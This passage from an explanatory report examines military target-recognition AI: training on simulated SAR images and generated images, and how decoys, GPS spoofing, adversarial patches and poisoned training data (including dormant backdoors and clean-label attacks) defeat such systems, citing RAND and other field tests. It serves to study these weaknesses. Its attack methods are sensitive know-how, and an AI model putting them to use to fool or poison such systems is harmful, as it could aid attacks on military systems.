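Here $A_k$ is the strength of an echo, $R_k$ is half the length of its round trip, and $\lambda$ is the radar's wavelength. If the wavelength is 3 centimetres and a pixel contains two equal echoes, moving the source of one 7.5 millimetres further away can turn the pixel from bright to dark. Finally, the simulator blurs the picture to match the radar's resolution and adds noise.

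Simplifying assumptions enter at several points:

- The 3D model may not match the vehicle. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, used models from the internet. Their bulldozer was 30 centimetres too long, their truck had no front winch, and they had treated a log on the back of an anti-aircraft gun as metal.
- Exact calculations of radio waves are too slow for thousands of images, so engineers use rays and approximate formulas. These can leave out effects such as waves bending around edges.
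- A real radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses as it flies past. Fast simulators compute the echoes only once, for the middle of the flight path.
- Engineers rarely know how rough or wet the ground under the vehicle will be.

### Training on simulated images and testing on real ones

Camus works at Scalian DS, a French company that develops radar simulators, including one for the French defence ministry. The company's engineers train recognisers on simulated images alone and test them on real images from the MSTAR benchmark.

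For the 2022 experiment, the team simulated MSTAR's ten vehicle types from every side, in half-degree steps, at three radar elevation angles. Producing the 21,600 images took two ordinary computers two weeks. A standard neural network trained on them correctly identified the vehicle in only 24% of real images, when guessing would give about 10%. A better training method raised this to 75%. Much of the gain came from randomly varying the noise, resolution, ground brightness and vehicle position each time the program used an image, and deleting some of the brightest spots.

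*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators. MOCEM, the older one, searches the 3D model for shapes that give strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and applies a formula to each. Salsa follows rays through up to five bounces, whatever shapes they hit. The study used the same 3D models, materials and training method for both, so any difference in the scores should come from the simulators.

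Recognisers trained on MOCEM's images were right 80.58% of the time, those trained on Salsa's 86.35%, and those trained on both 87.91%. Combining the sets was meant to help because two simulators with different simplifications would make different errors. It did help, but only slightly. Adding MOCEM's images removed about one in nine of the mistakes made with Salsa's alone, whereas switching from MOCEM to Salsa removed nearly a third. Many of the remaining mistakes were understandable. The recogniser took a fifth of the T-72 tanks for T-62s, and counting all main battle tanks as one class raises accuracy to 92%.

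*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, August 2026) reports that Salsa can produce 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Recognisers trained on these images score about 86%. Training each model takes a few hours, which is now longer than simulating the images.

The team used this speed to test how modeling the ground affects accuracy. Accuracy was 78% when it left out reflections between the vehicle and the ground, 79% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% with nine kinds of rough ground. When the team mixed all nine at random during training, single models averaged 86.5%, as good as the best single surface. So engineers who don't know the ground in advance can do about as well as those who guess it correctly.

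These results are impressive for recognisers trained on no real images, but MSTAR is an easy test, and the simulator copies the characteristics of the radar that took the MSTAR images. The company has also been testing on MSTAR since at least 2022, so its methods may now suit that dataset better than others. Camus and colleagues reported in 2025 that a blind test with different vehicles and a different radar gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they published no figures for it.

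Finding vehicles in a large scene is a separate task from identifying their type. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) pasted simulated vehicles into real radar backgrounds and trained detectors only to locate them. On real vehicles pasted into other real backgrounds, the better detector scored 91% on average precision, a measure that falls when a detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. That score accepts boxes that overlap a vehicle only loosely. The score was 83% under the usual rule, which requires closer overlap.

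### Images from generative models

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a written description. It needs no 3D model or simulation of radar physics. But general-purpose diffusion models were trained on few military scenes, so they can produce a convincing armoured vehicle but can't reliably produce a specific type, such as a Boxer or a BTR-80.

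In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (April 2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a way around this. They collected photographs of 15 types of military vehicle from the web and used either 8 or 24 of each type to fine-tune a diffusion model called FLUX, making a separate version for each type. A language model wrote new scene descriptions, and each version of FLUX generated 150 images from them. The team then trained a detector on the real photographs, with and without the generated images, and tested it on 449 other real photographs.

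For comparison, the team also rendered 150 pictures of each vehicle from 3D models. In a last variant, it gave FLUX the outlines of those renderings to follow. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100:

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
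| Real, FLUX and 3D renderings | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, FLUX with outlines, and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The generated images added 8 points when there were 8 photographs of each vehicle, and about 3 points when there were 24. Sixteen more real photographs of each vehicle added 20 points, so they helped far more than 150 generated ones. An army that can get more real photographs should do so before generating any images. Renderings also helped more than FLUX's images, probably because they showed the vehicles from more directions. FLUX tended to draw vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, even when the description specified another angle.

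The experiment used more real data than the "8" and "24" in its labels, because the team chose the best version of each detector by testing it on another ten real photographs of each vehicle. An army with only eight photographs wouldn't have those extra ten. The test photographs were mostly close-ups, so the results may not carry over to small, distant vehicles.

A diffusion model also has to fill in whatever its examples leave out. If all eight photographs show a launcher from the front, FLUX can generate a plausible rear view, but nothing ensures that it matches the real launcher.

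### Pretrained models with few or no military examples

A general vision model learns from huge numbers of pictures, most of them without labels. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and similar objects tend to get similar lists. Engineers can then label a few military pictures and give each new picture the label of the closest one. They can also adjust the model itself. (Anyone who downloads such a model inherits whatever an enemy may have planted in its training data.)

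Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, may need no military examples from the user. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) had a detector draw boxes around anything that looked like a vehicle, then used a second model to name what was in each box. One test used photographs of eight types of military vehicle. When GPT-4o could choose from a list and had to describe the vehicle first, it was right 74% of the time at one kilometre, 73% at two, and only 36% between three and five.

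GPT-4o is now several generations old, and current models probably do better, especially at close range. But a better model can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, so accuracy is still likely to drop somewhat with distance. Weather also causes mistakes. In one image with simulated rain, GPT-4o misidentified a tank as a boat.

Detectors have more trouble with aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for any object a user names. The best one found about 25% of the objects in aerial images, and its scores imply that only about 31% of its detections were correct.

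Radar images are harder still for pretrained models. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which general-purpose models scored close to zero on radar tasks, apart from counting, unless engineers first trained them on radar images. To measure how much such training helps, Nathan Inkawhich of the US Air Force Research Laboratory gave 16 models ten recognition tests in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025). Each model kept its parameters fixed and matched new images to the closest labelled ones. The best model trained only on web pictures, with nearly seven billion parameters, averaged 34%.

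Inkawhich then took a much smaller web-trained model, which averaged 30%, and trained it further on about 110,000 radar images without labels. This raised its average to 62%, and adding another 68,000 images raised it to 80%. The added images came from the training part of ATRNet-STAR, the Chinese dataset behind seven of the ten tests, so the model had already seen similar vehicles through the same radar.

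With ten labelled images of each vehicle type and some adjustment of the model's parameters, the version pretrained on unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images beat the others by more than 20 points. Pretraining of this kind helps armies that have plenty of radar recordings but few analysts to label them. However, much of the benefit depends on having images of the right vehicles, and if an enemy keeps its launchers hidden, an army can't collect even unlabelled images of them.

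The accuracy of pretrained models also depends heavily on the test, so a high score on one test doesn't show that the shortage is nearly over. In *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification*, Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025) reached 95.9% on MSTAR with ten labelled images per vehicle, after pretraining on a different radar dataset. Inkawhich's model, which used 110,000 radar images, scored 96.5% on MSTAR's standard test but only 21% on an ATRNet-STAR test with 40 vehicle types, where the labelled images had simple backgrounds and the new ones had cluttered ones.

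In *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026) tested recognition of ten types of civilian vehicle in radar images recorded by an aircraft over Dayton, Ohio. The images are grainy, and many of the vehicles look alike. DINOv3, a leading general vision model from Meta, scored 26.9% with its parameters fixed. The score rose to 33.3% after the team adjusted the model and trained it to place each radar image near the average of ordinary aerial photographs of the same vehicle type. The training set had more than 450,000 radar images, but only 353 showed the rarest type. Even with a strong pretrained model and a large archive, a recogniser can still be wrong two-thirds of the time.

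### Designs that nobody has seen

A simulator can vary only what its makers know about. Engineers can turn the turret, wet the ground or add noise, but they can't compute the radar echo of a launcher whose shape they have never seen. Generative and pretrained models have the same limitation, since they learn from existing pictures. Simulating more images of known launchers therefore still leaves a hidden launcher as a class missing from the training data.

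The usual reply is that engineers don't need to predict the enemy's design exactly. If they vary the simulated world widely enough, the real one may look like another variation. Roboticists developed this method, called domain randomisation, to train robots in simulation.

The evidence for the reply is good when the conditions are unfamiliar. In the 2022 experiment, Camus and colleagues replaced a fixed guess about the ground's brightness with random values for the ground and the other settings. Accuracy rose from 43% to 50% if the guess had been nearly right, and from 26% to 50% if it had been badly wrong. The mixture of nine ground surfaces in 2026 provides similar evidence.

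The results are less clear for unfamiliar versions of a familiar vehicle. An earlier American dataset, SAMPLE, pairs real radar images with detailed simulations of the same vehicles. The best of a group of training methods scored 91% on it. Camus and colleagues then added real images of other versions of two vehicles and stopped aligning the real images with the simulated ones. The best score fell to 49%. Randomly shifting the training images raised it to 66%, so misalignment caused some of the loss, but much of it remained.

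Real training images don't solve this problem either. When the French team trained a network on real images of one version of the T-72, it recognised that version 93% of the time and other versions only 72% of the time. The team's recogniser trained on simulated images, with a single T-72 model from the internet, was right 77% of the time across all the versions. Some of this difference may be due to the training method, because the network trained on real images was older and was trained without random variation.

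The French tests don't support the reply for a completely new type of vehicle, because the team had simulated every type they tested. A recogniser can't name a type it has no label for, but it might still give a useful broad label. Suppose engineers simulate imaginary launchers between 10 and 14 metres long, with three to six axles and one to four missile tubes. A new launcher with five axles and two tubes would fall within those ranges, and the recogniser might well call it a launcher, but a launcher built to look like a shipping container would fall outside them.

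The engineers could widen the range to include containers, but the recogniser would misidentify more ordinary trucks as launchers. On the road network described earlier, with 99 trucks for every launcher, raising the share of misidentified trucks from 5% to 10% would add 495 false alarms for every 10,000 vehicles.

Simulation is more useful once somebody has seen the new design. Camus and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they can train a recogniser within hours if they have 3D models of the vehicles. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) describes a method that builds the 3D model from ordinary overhead pictures, with help from a generative model, and then uses a simulator to compute radar images from it. Engineers could therefore train a radar recogniser within days of a photograph taken on the first day of a war,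 although they would have to guess at the materials and at any side the camera missed.

That doesn't work for a radar's wartime reserve mode, which photographs can't show. Engineers can simulate thousands of random pulse patterns, but until somebody records the real mode, they can't know which of those patterns, if any, to label as the enemy's.

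## Spoofing a system in use with decoys, patterns and false signals

Even a recogniser trained on thousands of good real or simulated pictures of a launcher can mistake a wooden copy for a real launcher. Using a decoy like this is a form of spoofing, because it misleads a system already in use.

An army may use spoofing to hide a real target from a recogniser or to make the recogniser raise an alarm over a false one. Hiding protects one vehicle at a time, while false targets help every real vehicle in the area by using up missiles and analysts' time.

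There are three main ways to do it:

- Decoys and camouflage change what is physically in front of the sensor.
- An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern computed to make a model misread what its camera sees.
- False signals imitate a radar echo, a radio or a navigation satellite.

Good decoys and false signals can fool people as well as software, but a patch usually fools only the model. A person would still see the truck, with a strange poster on its roof. Some tricks need very little skill. Popular Science describes researchers who got a Tesla to accelerate to 85 mph by putting tape on a 35 mph sign, and others who got an image-recognition model to call an apple an iPod by sticking a label on it.

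### Decoys and disguises in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles. Within a few weeks the copies had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine uses HIMARS look-alike wooden decoys to lure Russia* (2022), which summarises a Washington Post report. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles* attributes the figure to an anonymous Ukrainian official, and Ukraine had good reason to publicise a success.

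Ukraine has since done the same with Patriot air defence systems. By May 2025 Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five, and later that year up to five more, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, a Modern War Institute article by two American officers, gives these figures and attributes the discrepancy to decoys made of painted wood, metal and broken equipment, though Russia may also have exaggerated. The decoys don't have to be very good because Russian drones send back low-resolution video. Crews stay nearby to move the fake radar and launchers, and after a strike they tend to the wreckage as if it were real.

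These cases are good evidence that decoys work against people watching drone video. They are weaker evidence that decoys work against recognition software, because neither account says that software chose the targets, although it would get the same blurred pictures.

In 2023 satellite images showed that Russia had disguised bombers at its Engels air base by covering their wings and fuselages with car tyres. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) reports that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* argues that Russia was worried about missiles such as Storm Shadow, which compare an infrared picture of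 the target with a stored library. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels as decoys.

The Black Sea Fleet seems to have tried something similar with paint that suppresses infrared. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* says the new colours appeared around the time Ukraine started using Storm Shadow. Neither Moore nor The War Zone says how many missiles missed because of tyres or paint, so we can infer Russia's probable intent but not how well these measures worked.

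### What 100 decoys do to a list of targets

Suppose an army has 20 launchers and puts out 100 decoys. The enemy's recogniser flags 90% of both, so it reports 108 targets, of which 18 are real. The ratio of real to false alarms is

$$\frac{20}{100}\times\frac{0.9}{0.9}=\frac{1}{5}$$

so one alarm in six is correct. A recogniser that finds more of everything doesn't help. If it flagged all the launchers and all the decoys, it would report 120 targets, of which 20 are real, which is still one in six. It has to respond differently to decoys and launchers. If it flagged only 30% of the decoys, 18 of its 48 alarms would be real, or 37.5%.

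With 30 missiles and no way to tell the 108 targets apart, the enemy would hit about five real launchers. Without the decoys, it could have hit all 18 that the recogniser found. It could also ask analysts to look more closely, but at ten minutes per target that would take 18 hours, long enough for a mobile launcher to move. The American officers make the same point about the Patriots, where a decoy delays the attack even if Russia eventually identifies it.

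This is the label-shift problem of the trucks and launchers again, except that the enemy now decides the proportions.

### False positions in the Strait of Hormuz

A GPS receiver works out its position from signals sent by satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. A spoofer imitates the signals from all these satellites using a single antenna, and a receiver that accepts the false signals calculates the wrong position.

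After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, ships in the Persian Gulf appeared to be at airports, far inland and on top of a nuclear power plant. The maritime intelligence firm Windward counted more than 1,100 vessels with interference in one 24-hour period, according to Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens*. Ships broadcast their positions to others through a beacon called AIS, which takes its data from the ship's GPS receiver. One false GPS signal therefore removed a ship from its true position on other people's screens and showed it somewhere else, achieving both aims of spoofing.

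Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* reports that Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer who built an early civilian spoofer, was "quite certain" that Iran was responsible. Many of the false tracks were large circles, which an experienced crew soon recognises. But *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) also describes false tracks in which ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the strait. A program that only checked for ships on dry land would miss these tracks.

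None of these reports shows that the signals misled a weapon or a decision-support system. But a system that combined AIS with radar and satellite images would have had to choose between conflicting positions, and one that relied on AIS would have put hundreds of ships in the wrong place.

In March 2022 American intelligence officials found that Russia's Iskander-M missiles were releasing small decoys over Ukraine. The decoys transmitted radio signals to confuse radars and gave off heat to attract interceptors, according to *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022).

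### How a computed pattern fools a model

An army can build a wooden decoy launcher without knowing anything about the enemy's software, but to design an adversarial patch it needs the enemy's model or a reasonable imitation of it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss, and the attacker adjusts the picture to increase that loss without changing the parameters.

Even tiny adjustments can work because a picture contains so many numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Suppose a slight change to any one number moves the model's raw score by 0.001, up or down. Random changes to all of them mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.06 in total. If the attacker makes every change push the score in the same direction, it moves by about 3, which may well be enough to change the model's answer. A patch covers only a small part of the picture,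 so it has to make much larger changes there.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American research organisation RAND, is the main sceptical study of such attacks. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagine American forces searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, SAR and intercepted communications, and ask whether the enemy could hide it. They conclude that these attacks are a smaller risk than academic papers imply.

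The first experiment measured how much an attacker has to know about a model to fool it. The team trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it classified 73% of pictures correctly. The team then altered new pictures digitally. An attacker without access to the network trained a substitute, computed changes that fooled the substitute and tried them on the original.

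| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters, design and training data | 8% |
| Its design and training data | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Guessing would give 10%, so even the least informed attacker made the model nearly useless. Secrecy was worth only ten percentage points. When the attacker also had to train its substitute on blurred pictures, accuracy after the attack was 20%, which is hardly better. (The team also tried dividing the training data among several models as a defence, but this made each of them weaker.)

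These are the study's most alarming results, but also its least realistic, because the attacker could change every pixel in a picture. In practice, that means breaking into the computers that handle the images, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy with that access could do more destructive things. They also suspect that the uninformed attacker did well because CIFAR-10's pictures are so uniform, which made it easy to train a similar model. An enemy without pictures from American drones might find it harder to train one, unless it recovered a munition with the model still on board.

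### The Jeep in the desert

For the second experiment, the team printed patches up to four feet square and put them on a Jeep Wrangler and along its route through a property in the California desert. A drone filmed the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet. The team had designed the patches with full knowledge of the models, which should have made the patches more effective.

The patches did work when the team added them to images digitally. A model trained on overhead photographs of cars had an average precision of 45% on clean images. A large patch reduced this to zero, while a random pattern of the same size reduced it only to 27%, so the computed design mattered.

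The printed patches did much worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, they could make a model detect the Jeep as two objects, but only up to an altitude of about 100 feet. In the team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. The two accounts probably differ because the patches were supposed to create many false detections and suppress real ones, and splitting the Jeep in two does neither. If so, 100 feet overstates their effective range.

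Hartnett and colleagues think the main problem was scale. In one digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. But the team had designed some patches for satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres across. The printed version was 1.2 metres across, a fortieth of that. Only one patch was designed to cope with changes of size, and only between half and double its original size.

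Zhang and colleagues infer that an enemy might need patches the size of football fields to fool a distant aircraft. Their inference holds if the aircraft's camera shows the ground in less detail than the drone's did. But a telephoto lens that showed the Jeep as clearly from 25,000 feet as the drone did from 100 would show the patch just as clearly, so it is better to express the limit as the number of pixels covering the patch than as an altitude.

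### Cars, model cars and simulated vehicles

An Australian team's attack was more successful. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on three real cars and filmed them from above. They had designed each patch for a particular detector, printed size and filming location. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, give the camera heights as about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). The patches were about as wide as RAND's, so 100 feet isn't a general limit.

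How well the patches worked depended on the conditions. With a patch on its roof, a white car's average detection score fell by 80% in a shaded side street but by only 25% in a sunny car park. If the detector normally gave the car 0.9 and counted any score above 0.5 as a detection, the patch would hide the car only in the side street. Woo and Lee's 2026 paper repeats the physical results from 2021 and adds only digital experiments, so it doesn't confirm that the patches work in physical tests.

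*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, September 2026) reports the newest physical test. It used only colours that the team's printer could reproduce and patches small enough for a flat panel on a vehicle. In simulation, with the camera almost directly overhead, a patch defeated a pixel-labelling model in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell as the camera moved to the side, reaching zero beyond 60 degrees from the vertical.

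The team then printed the patch and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attempts at the simulated heights worked. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the rate of about 12% predicted from the simulations. The test rules out a reliable patch but can't show whether the patch works occasionally or never.

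Two other results from this study help explain why demonstrations look more impressive than field tests. A patch designed for one image removed 47% of the vehicle's dots outside the area the patch covered, but one designed to work on every vehicle removed only 6.5%. Against programs that draw boxes around vehicles, a plain object of the same size accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the patch's apparent success, so a tarpaulin might do nearly as well.

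Other recent work is also inconclusive. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) calls its tests real-world, but they used 1:24 scale model cars. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its computed clothing patterns significantly reduce detection by drones, whereas *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which is about defence, explicitly doesn't claim that its patterns hide anything outside a computer. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a patch on a full-size vehicle filmed outdoors from an aircraft. RAND's conclusion that patches are hard to use from the air still looks right, but its claim that they don't work above 100 feet was too strong.

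### A glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also think a clever program could accurately track a vehicle on video even if a patch fooled the recogniser in 99% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the recogniser would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, and the program could build a track from those identifications.

They say in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors, which is as doubtful here as it was for the Ukrainian drone video. The results above show that a patch's success depends on height, angle and probably light. These change little in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that fails in one frame will probably fail in the next few dozen.

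If each failure lasts $k$ frames, the average time from the start of one to the start of the next is

$$\frac{k}{0.01\times 30}\ \text{seconds}$$

With $k=1$, this gives RAND's 3.3 seconds. If failures last three seconds, $k$ is 90 and the vehicle is exposed once every five minutes. A drone that watches for ten seconds has a 95% chance of identifying the vehicle correctly at least once if the frames are independent, but only about a 4% chance if failures come in three-second runs.

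Runs also help the side that is searching, because ninety correct frames in a row are more convincing than a single one, which looks like a false alarm. If the recogniser raises false alarms in 1% of frames, they will be as common as RAND's isolated glimpses, and the clever program will have trouble telling which to follow.

A patch that works 99% of the time is also much better than any in the outdoor tests. A patch that works half the time leaves the vehicle visible for half of a long flight, whether its failures are clustered or spread out. So RAND is probably right that today's patches are a poor way to hide a moving vehicle, but the 3.3-second estimate adds little support.

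### Radar reflectors and disguised voices

Paint doesn't help much against radar, so RAND tested corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that send radar waves back to their source. A reflector one foot wide can appear as bright on radar as a very large object and hide whatever is near it.

Researchers trained a model to find and name MSTAR vehicles pasted into SAR scenes. Its average precision was 57%. Adding a simulated reflector to the centre of each vehicle cut this to 32%, while scattering reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors on the vehicles raised average precision to 56%.

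The recovery was almost complete, but the whole experiment was done on a computer, and the model was retrained on the same kind of reflector in the same position. Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors, or enough small ones, would hide the scene completely. Retraining couldn't help then, because the image would no longer show the vehicle. But such bright spots would attract attention, and the searchers could send an aircraft with a camera to check.

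In the last experiment, the team tried to disguise voices from software that identifies speakers of Mandarin. The software was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% after a computed attack, 56% with ordinary static added, and 32% at a slightly lower sampling rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription software. That attack also stopped working when the team played it aloud or sent it by radio. Still, the simple methods worked better than the sophisticated one, just as wooden launchers have a better wartime record than patches.

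### Retraining after a new deception

RAND could retrain its radar model quickly because it had made the reflectors itself, so it knew what they looked like, where they were and which vehicle was under each one. An army facing a new deception has to find these things out.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that a software update can go out within hours. They describe the time needed to notice the deception as "highly variable" and partly dependent on luck. Moore similarly worried that if it takes six months to label pictures of bombers with tyres and retrain a model, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Moore wanted the people using the software to be able to label new pictures and retrain models themselves.

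A model retrained on pictures of bombers covered with tyres may not recognise a bomber under planks or nets. Once somebody has noticed the tyres, engineers can digitally add them to old pictures instead of waiting for hundreds of new ones. They could also add planks, but they would be guessing what the enemy will use next.

A successful disguise is harder to notice than a decoy because the recogniser does not flag it, so no analyst looks at the image or labels it. A decoy attracts attention, and a close look at the strike video may show splintered wood. The attacker then has a labelled example of a decoy, unless someone records it as a destroyed launcher and adds it to the training data with that label.

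RAND's study doesn't test decoys. It covers only hiding, and leaves deception for later work because of limited time and resources and the sponsor's preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest in a note that decoys could help the defender by supplying pictures to train on. That works if the sensor records a difference between a decoy and a launcher, such as the heat of an engine. If both produce the same blurred shape in the drone's video, a thousand labelled decoys won't teach a model to separate them, and only one alarm in six in the earlier example will still be real.

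## How poisoned training data changes what a system learns

Unlike a decoy, poisoned training data change the model itself. A few false examples can have a large effect or almost none, depending on what the attacker wants the model to get wrong and whether the genuine data contradict the false examples.

### The attacker's problem

Poisoning is a problem with two levels, because the attacker has to choose false examples before the defender trains on them. Write $D$ for the genuine examples and $P$ for the false ones. The defender doesn't know which are which, and fits a model to everything:

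$$\hat f_P=\arg\min_f\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}\ell\big(f(x),y\big)$$

The attacker can plant at most $k$ examples and wants the set that makes the resulting model most useful to it:

$$\max_{P,\ |P|\le k} A\big(\hat f_P\big)$$

Here $A$ measures the attacker's success, such as the share of launchers that the model classifies as trucks. The attacker can't choose the parameters directly and has to predict how each possible set of poisoned examples will change them. An exact prediction requires training a whole model. If that takes an hour, trying 1,000 sets takes about six weeks, so attackers rely on approximations. They also may not know $D$.

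### Damage, targeted errors and backdoors

Attackers can aim at different kinds of error:

- General degradation makes the model worse at everything. Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a US Marine Corps thesis, describes an experiment from 2012 in which one malicious entry made a simple classifier misclassify test examples indiscriminately.
- A targeted error affects one object or class, such as short launchers, and leaves most other answers alone.
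- A backdoor produces an error only when a chosen trigger appears in the input.

If the test data are clean, ordinary testing should reveal general degradation and may reveal a targeted error. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoDetect* that engineers will notice during evaluation if a military detector fails completely on one class. A backdoor can pass the same evaluation because none of the test images contains the trigger. Researchers therefore measure both the backdoor's success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen answer, and the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

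An attacker may leave a backdoor unused for the same reason a radar crew saves a wartime reserve mode. Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that such poisoning can stay inactive until a crisis. Meanwhile, the defender can't be sure whether a model has been poisoned.

Poisoned data also differs in how it looks to a person checking it. In a dirty-label attack the label is wrong, so a picture of a launcher might be labeled "truck". In a clean-label attack the label looks correct, but the attacker has subtly altered the picture. Liezenga and colleagues consider clean-label attacks more realistic because the attacker needs access only to the raw images. However, it is hard to make alterations that are both effective and invisible. Strom criticizes early poisoning research for mostly ignoring the possibility that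 a person would label the planted data.

### Ten false trucks

Suppose a recogniser classifies vehicles by length alone. Trucks average 8 metres and launchers 12, so it puts the boundary halfway between them, at 10 metres, and labels anything longer a launcher.

The archive has ten real trucks, and an attacker adds ten false "trucks", each 14 metres long. This raises the average truck length to 11 metres and moves the boundary between trucks and launchers to 11.5 metres. The recogniser now classifies an 11-metre launcher, which it used to identify correctly, as a truck.

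If the archive had 1,000 real trucks, the same ten false ones would raise the average only to 8.06 metres and the boundary to 10.03. With $n$ real trucks and $k$ false ones, the boundary moves by

$$\frac{k}{n+k}\times\frac{14-8}{2}\ \text{metres}$$

so only the share of false trucks matters. To push the boundary to 11.5 metres against 1,000 real trucks, the attacker would need 1,000 false ones. Ten would still be enough if they averaged 311 metres in length, but somebody would probably ask about them.

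This kind of poisoning is also fairly easy to notice by testing the system on clean data. If launcher lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, moving the boundary from 10 to 11.5 metres raises the share of missed launchers from 2% to 31%.

An attacker can poison the archive with correctly labelled pictures. Planting pictures of ten real trucks that are 14 metres long, for example, would make the archive misleading about how long trucks usually are. An inspector who checked the labels one by one would find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the selection of pictures.

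### The Marine Corps comparison

Strom, a Marine major, asked in a thesis whether poisoning a model takes fewer resources than spoofing it. The thesis compares the two on simulated data, with points in two clusters on a flat plane. The classifier, linear discriminant analysis, is a more elaborate version of the length rule. It draws a straight boundary between the clusters based on their averages and spread.

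For each target point, Strom calculated two distances. The first was how far the target had to move to cross the boundary. Moving it this way creates an adversarial example, the kind of computed spoofing that adversarial patches use. The second was how far one training point had to move for the retrained classifier to get the unmoved target wrong. Over 10,000 trials, the second distance was on average 164.9 times as large as the first. Poisoning also caused many other errors, leaving the classifiers only 77.5% as accurate as before, so one that started at 95% would drop to about 74%.

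The truck example suggests why the ratio is so large. To spoof the recogniser, the owner of an 11-metre launcher must make it look 1 metre shorter. To poison it, the attacker must move the boundary up by 1 metre, which means raising the average truck length by 2 metres. If the archive holds ten trucks, an attacker who changes only one must add 20 metres to it. With 80 trucks, the attacker must add 160 metres. The ratio is twice the number of trucks, so it has no upper limit. Strom's classifier is more complicated, but 164.9 probably depends heavily on the number of training points. It also depends on the rule that the attacker may change only one point. An attacker who could alter all ten trucks would need to add only 2 metres to each.

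The comparison also leaves out a major advantage of poisoning. A spoofer has to disguise every launcher, whereas a poisoned boundary affects how every weapon running the model classifies launchers near 11 metres.

Strom assumed that the attacker knew the training data and the algorithm. An attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage. Strom also tried a second type of classifier, a support vector machine, but the poisoning worked too inconsistently to give a ratio. The thesis is good evidence that moving a simple boundary with a single false example is difficult. Strom didn't test backdoors, which don't need to move the boundary.

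### 250 documents

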